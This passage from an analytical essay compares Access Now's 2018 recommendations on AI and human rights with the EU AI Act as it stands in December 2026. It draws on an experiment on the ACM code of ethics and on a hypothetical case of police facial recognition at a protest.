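The participants also generally accepted that ethics alone was not enough for dangerous uses such as facial recognition. If each state could interpret ethical principles as it liked, millions of people would have little or no recourse. Access Now gave examples of authorities and companies that faced questions only after they had acted. Schools in France and Sweden had tried facial recognition, and the company PimEyes had built a searchable database of 900 million faces. Journalists drew attention to these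 cases and authorities intervened, but people cannot rely on journalists to notice such uses.

A majority wanted the EU to intervene but disagreed about how far it should go. Campaigners wanted binding obligations and an EU-wide ban on certain uses. Some governments wanted "light-touch" rules. Business representatives supported sorting AI into low-risk and high-risk uses, as long as companies could assess themselves and had no legal duties before putting a system on the market. For an applicant rejected by a recruitment program, the business position might differ little from voluntary ethics.

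Opinion may well have moved between 2018, when Access Now's experts were divided over ethics, and the follow-up. But the two reports cannot measure the change, because Access Now chose whom to consult both times and used different methods. They also record what people thought about voluntary principles, not whether such principles work.

### Whether codes change conduct

In the same month that the original survey appeared, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) of North Carolina State University presented an experiment on that question, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at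 random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most adapted from developers' posts on an online forum or from an earlier study. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between those who had seen the code and those who had not, among either students or professionals. The result held when they counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

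On some dilemmas, the code of ethics had little room to improve students' answers. One was whether to take a company's source code home on a personal drive or stay late at work. Of the 29 students who had seen the code of ethics, 27 chose to stay, as did 32 of the 34 who had not. On a dilemma about collecting users' data, 15 of the 29 students who had seen it chose the second option, compared with 12 of the 34 who had not. That difference might reflect a real effect, but the groups were too small to distinguish it from chance, and McNamara and colleagues acknowledged that a larger sample might give significant results.

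The experiment also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested only whether the code's text adds anything to a general appeal to ethics.

Earlier research on other professions was mixed. Several studies found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and others found no effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the evidence as more settled, citing the ACM experiment and saying that several other studies support the idea that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. The mixed results justify a weaker conclusion, that nobody should assume a code works just because a company has published one.

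*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software workers, suggests one reason why ethics codes might fail. Of the 22 respondents who put release deadlines first, 14 said that this priority interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Those who put high-quality standards first reported significantly less interference. The groups are very small and the answers are self-reported, but it is easy to believe that people put a deadline ahead of an ethical principle when only missing the deadline has consequences.

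Neither study shows that binding law would do better, because neither compared a code with a law. Nobody in the experiment faced a regulator, a fine or a lawsuit. One of its dilemmas was based on Volkswagen, which had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only when they detected an official test. The company cheated even though the emissions limits were binding. Its engineers objected to managers but did not go to the authorities. By 2018, however, the scandal had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion, which a voluntary code could not have forced it to pay.

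## The recommendations and what the AI Act did with them

Access Now closed its survey with two pages of conclusions, which mix firm demands with requests for further debate. The firm demands were that governments should:

- buy AI systems openly, disclose each system's purpose and parameters, and allow a period for public comment, while seeking out the groups it might affect;
- ensure that people know when an automated process makes or affects a decision about them;
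- keep a human involved in consequential decisions, so that anyone can question an important decision with another person;
- investigate systems for human rights risks before developing or acquiring them;
- prohibit their own use of AI where it harms human rights, and re-examine these red lines regularly;
- swiftly adopt a strong ePrivacy Regulation.

Access Now's conclusions on procurement are detailed enough for a legislator to draft a rule from, but in most of the others it called for further thought. On discrimination, it said that "more thought in this area is timely". On due process, it wanted "considerably more work", which is too vague to turn into a law on fair trials. It also asked for public debate about how purpose limitation could work with AI, and for "regulatory attention" to autonomous weapons. On jobs, it praised governments for funding retraining but requested nothing, although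 its analysis had called on states to protect people's rights at work.

Because of the misplaced text about discrimination, free expression has no recommendation of its own. In its earlier analysis, Access Now referred governments to David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression. Kaye wanted states to repeal laws that unduly restrict speech and to avoid making platforms monitor or filter content in advance.

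The call for red lines is the most ambitious of the recommendations and also the vaguest. Access Now did not name any use to prohibit, though some of its experts had suggested police facial recognition and autonomous weapons. It also did not say who would decide whether a use causes harm. It asked governments to "draw lines for themselves", so companies could continue with uses that were forbidden to the police.

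Access Now also wanted "a consolidated approach" across the EU. Its experts feared that a patchwork of rules would lead to "a race to the bottom or forum shopping", in which companies pick the country with the weakest law. Access Now did not say whether this approach required a new law.

### From White Paper to statute

The European Commission set out its ideas for AI legislation in a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* reports that 115 organisations called for changes that November in a joint statement Access Now had helped to draft. European Sources Online gives the later dates. National governments agreed their position on 6 December 2022, Parliament endorsed its own on 14 June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal that December. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523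 votes to 46, the Council followed on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

Access Now criticised the plans at each stage. *Trust and excellence* predicted that the White Paper's approach would produce neither trust nor excellence. When the Commission published its proposal, Access Now called the prohibitions "a first step" but "too limited". Its *Submission to the European Commissions Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) asked for an impact assessment of every high-risk system and a wider public database. Fanny Hidvégi said that Access Now's priority was "not to have an EU law on AI" but to have one that protected people's rights, which fits the caution of the 2018 report.

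By then its demands were much more specific. Sarah Chander of EDRi, another of the statement's drafters, told Computer Weekly that the Act needed at least full bans on public biometric identification and predictive policing, impact assessments by those who use AI, and redress for people harmed by AI. The 2018 survey had covered all these subjects but proposed neither ban.

The Act's prohibitions, human oversight requirements and duty to notify people resemble the survey's recommendations, but this is weak evidence of influence because regulators and expert bodies were already discussing the same ideas in the papers that Access Now surveyed. The evidence that Access Now influenced the Act concerns its later campaign, not the 2018 survey. The Commission had proposed four kinds of prohibition, and the final Act had eight. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly chapter, credits Access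 Now, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch with an important role in protecting fundamental rights during the negotiations. In *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*, Access Now welcomed a new ban on predicting individual crime and found significant improvements in line with the joint statement. Access Now was assessing its own campaign, though the sequence of events supports its account.

Legislators did refer to one older document in the Act's preamble, where they wrote that the rules for high-risk systems should take account of the High-Level Expert Group's ethics guidelines.

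### The law as it stands in December 2026

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. It prohibits some uses. It permits high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring and much police work, but imposes duties on the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it.

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift.

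In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards, which companies needed, and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would check compliance. They also wrote that the changes would not reduce the level of protection, which is hard to accept for the period of the delay. An applicant rejected by recruitment software in early 2027 will have to rely on the GDPR and equality law, much as in 2018. Older systems may avoid the requirements for longer, because the 2024 text covers those already in use only if their design or purpose changes significantly, and gives public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

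The Omnibus also added a ban to the Act on "nudification" apps, which produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by setting out to make such material.

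This comes close to the regular re-examination of red lines that Access Now wanted, and it binds companies as well as governments. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that a year after the original prohibitions began to apply, no authority had announced any action under them. Organisations may have been complying, or nobody may have been checking. Authorities had been able to issue fines for only about six months, and enforcement was divided among many national bodies.

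### Demands and outcomes

The table compares the survey's main recommendations with the Act. The EU has postponed some of the Act's duties, including those in Articles 14, 26 and 27.

| Access Now's request in 2018 | What the law provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open procurement with public comment | Public authorities must register their use of most listed high-risk systems (Article 49) | No comment period; police, migration and border entries are secret |
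| Notice of automated decisions | Deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them (Article 26) | Police follow the Police Directive's rules instead |
| Human review | Trained staff must be able to override a high-risk system (Articles 14 and 26); people can obtain an explanation (Article 86) | No new right to have a person reconsider the decision |
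| Investigation before purchase | Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | The deadline is first use, not purchase; most private employers are exempt |
| Red lines for governments | Eight prohibitions in 2024, extended in 2026, many of which also bind companies (Article 5) | Exceptions for police |
| Attention to autonomous weapons | None: the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2) | The whole subject |
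| A strong ePrivacy Regulation | None | The whole subject |

Recruitment software is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the retailer that rejected the 19-year-old after a webcam interview would have to tell him it was using such software. Under Article 86, he could demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. This settles the dispute over whether he has such a right, at least for high-risk systems. If the software claimed to read his emotions from his face, the Act might ban it altogether, because it prohibits inferring emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", though it is debatable whether a job interview counts as part of the workplace.

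But the retailer would not have to assess the effect on the applicant's fundamental rights. Article 27 requires that assessment only from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and those that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Access Now had asked in 2021 for some form of assessment for all high-risk systems. The Act does require the retailer to have somebody who can overrule the software, but it does not entitle the applicant to have that person look at his case. For that he would still have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, where the meaning of "solely" is disputed.

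The Act provides the consolidated approach, since one regulation applies in every member state. But a government may not restrict AI further unless the Act allows it. The Act permits stricter national laws on police use of biometric identification and on the protection of workers, two of the areas that worried Access Now most.

### Two texts outside the Act

Of the survey's firm demands, adoption of the ePrivacy Regulation was the easiest to check and failed most completely. The Commission proposed the regulation in 2017, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect Parliament and the national governments to agree. The confidentiality of communications therefore still depends on a 2002 directive.

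The Council of Europe went further than its experts had recommended in 2018 by drafting a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which it opened for signature in September 2024. States that join must apply the treaty to their public authorities but have some choice about how to deal with private companies, and they need not apply it to national security. Signing does not bind a state, and the treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

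### The protest in an EU city

The survey's hypothetical protest was set in London, which is no longer in the EU, so suppose the same head of state visits an EU capital instead. Some of the organisers have convictions for minor offences at earlier protests, and many of the protesters are Muslim. As they arrive, police cameras check their faces against a database.

Article 5 prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is preventing an imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of terrorism. The third is finding suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Minor protest offences do not qualify, so police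 could not lawfully scan a protest crowd to see who had come.

The visitor's presence gives police a better argument. If they had evidence of a plot to kill him, they could ask to use the cameras to find the plotter, provided the country had already passed a law allowing this. A court or independent authority would have to approve, although in an emergency police could start first and apply within 24 hours. They would also need to have assessed the effect on fundamental rights. Even then, they could use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they were looking for, not to identify several dozen demonstrators.

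Police who film the protest and search the recording that evening would face looser limits. The AI Act requires approval within 48 hours and a link to an offence, but it does not restrict these searches to a list of serious crimes, so a minor offence could be enough. Police need no approval to make an initial identification of a suspect from objective facts connected with the offence. These limits belong to the postponed high-risk duties, so they do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the Police Directive and national law govern these searches.

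Other software in the example picks out likely protesters from their contacts. The Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, but a program that predicts only attendance at a protest may fall outside the ban, because attending a protest is not a crime. It would probably count as high-risk profiling if police used it in an investigation. They would then have to assess its effects and register it in the non-public part of the database. The Act also forbids working out individuals' religion or political opinions from biometric data such as their faces, with an exception for some police sorting of that data, but this ban does not cover a list of someone's contacts.

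The arrests themselves mostly fall under other laws. The Act forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a facial recognition match, but an officer who checks the photograph before making the arrest may satisfy that rule. Whether there were grounds to hold anyone for six to twelve hours depends on national criminal procedure and the European Convention on Human Rights. The protesters could complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, but to get compensation they would have to go to court under other laws.

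None of the Act's rules would apply if the government used the system exclusively for national security, whichever agency operated the cameras. The word "exclusively" should stop police from relabelling an ordinary public order operation as national security. But that claim would be easier to make during a foreign head of state's visit, and protesters would struggle to disprove it without seeing the files.

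### A failure or a deliberate limit

When Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Access Now called it a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement. It objected to the police exceptions because they left much less than the full ban the joint statement had requested. The Act bans live facial recognition but allows it for certain purposes, and it barely restricts searches of recorded footage hours later.

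The drafters did not aim for a full ban. The prohibitions in the Commission's proposal were "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation", according to a 2021 working paper of the Council of the EU, and were meant to complement existing law on data protection, consumers and discrimination. According to its preamble, the Act is a law for the internal market that should encourage the use of AI while ensuring a high level of protection for fundamental rights. Supporters can also point out that most regulators elsewhere had issued only ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act is a large advance by the standard of the 2018 survey, which mainly objected to governments' reliance on soft law, but Access Now was judging it by the more demanding standard of its 2021 campaign.

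The argument that other laws fill the gaps works for the rejected applicant, who can rely on the GDPR and equality law, but not for one of the survey's examples, the police map of supposedly dangerous neighbourhoods. Such a map can fall outside data protection law entirely. The Act's ban on crime prediction covers only predictions about individuals, and its list of high-risk police systems does not clearly include maps of places. In 2022, Access Now objected to the lack of a ban on location-based prediction, but legislators did not include one in the final text.
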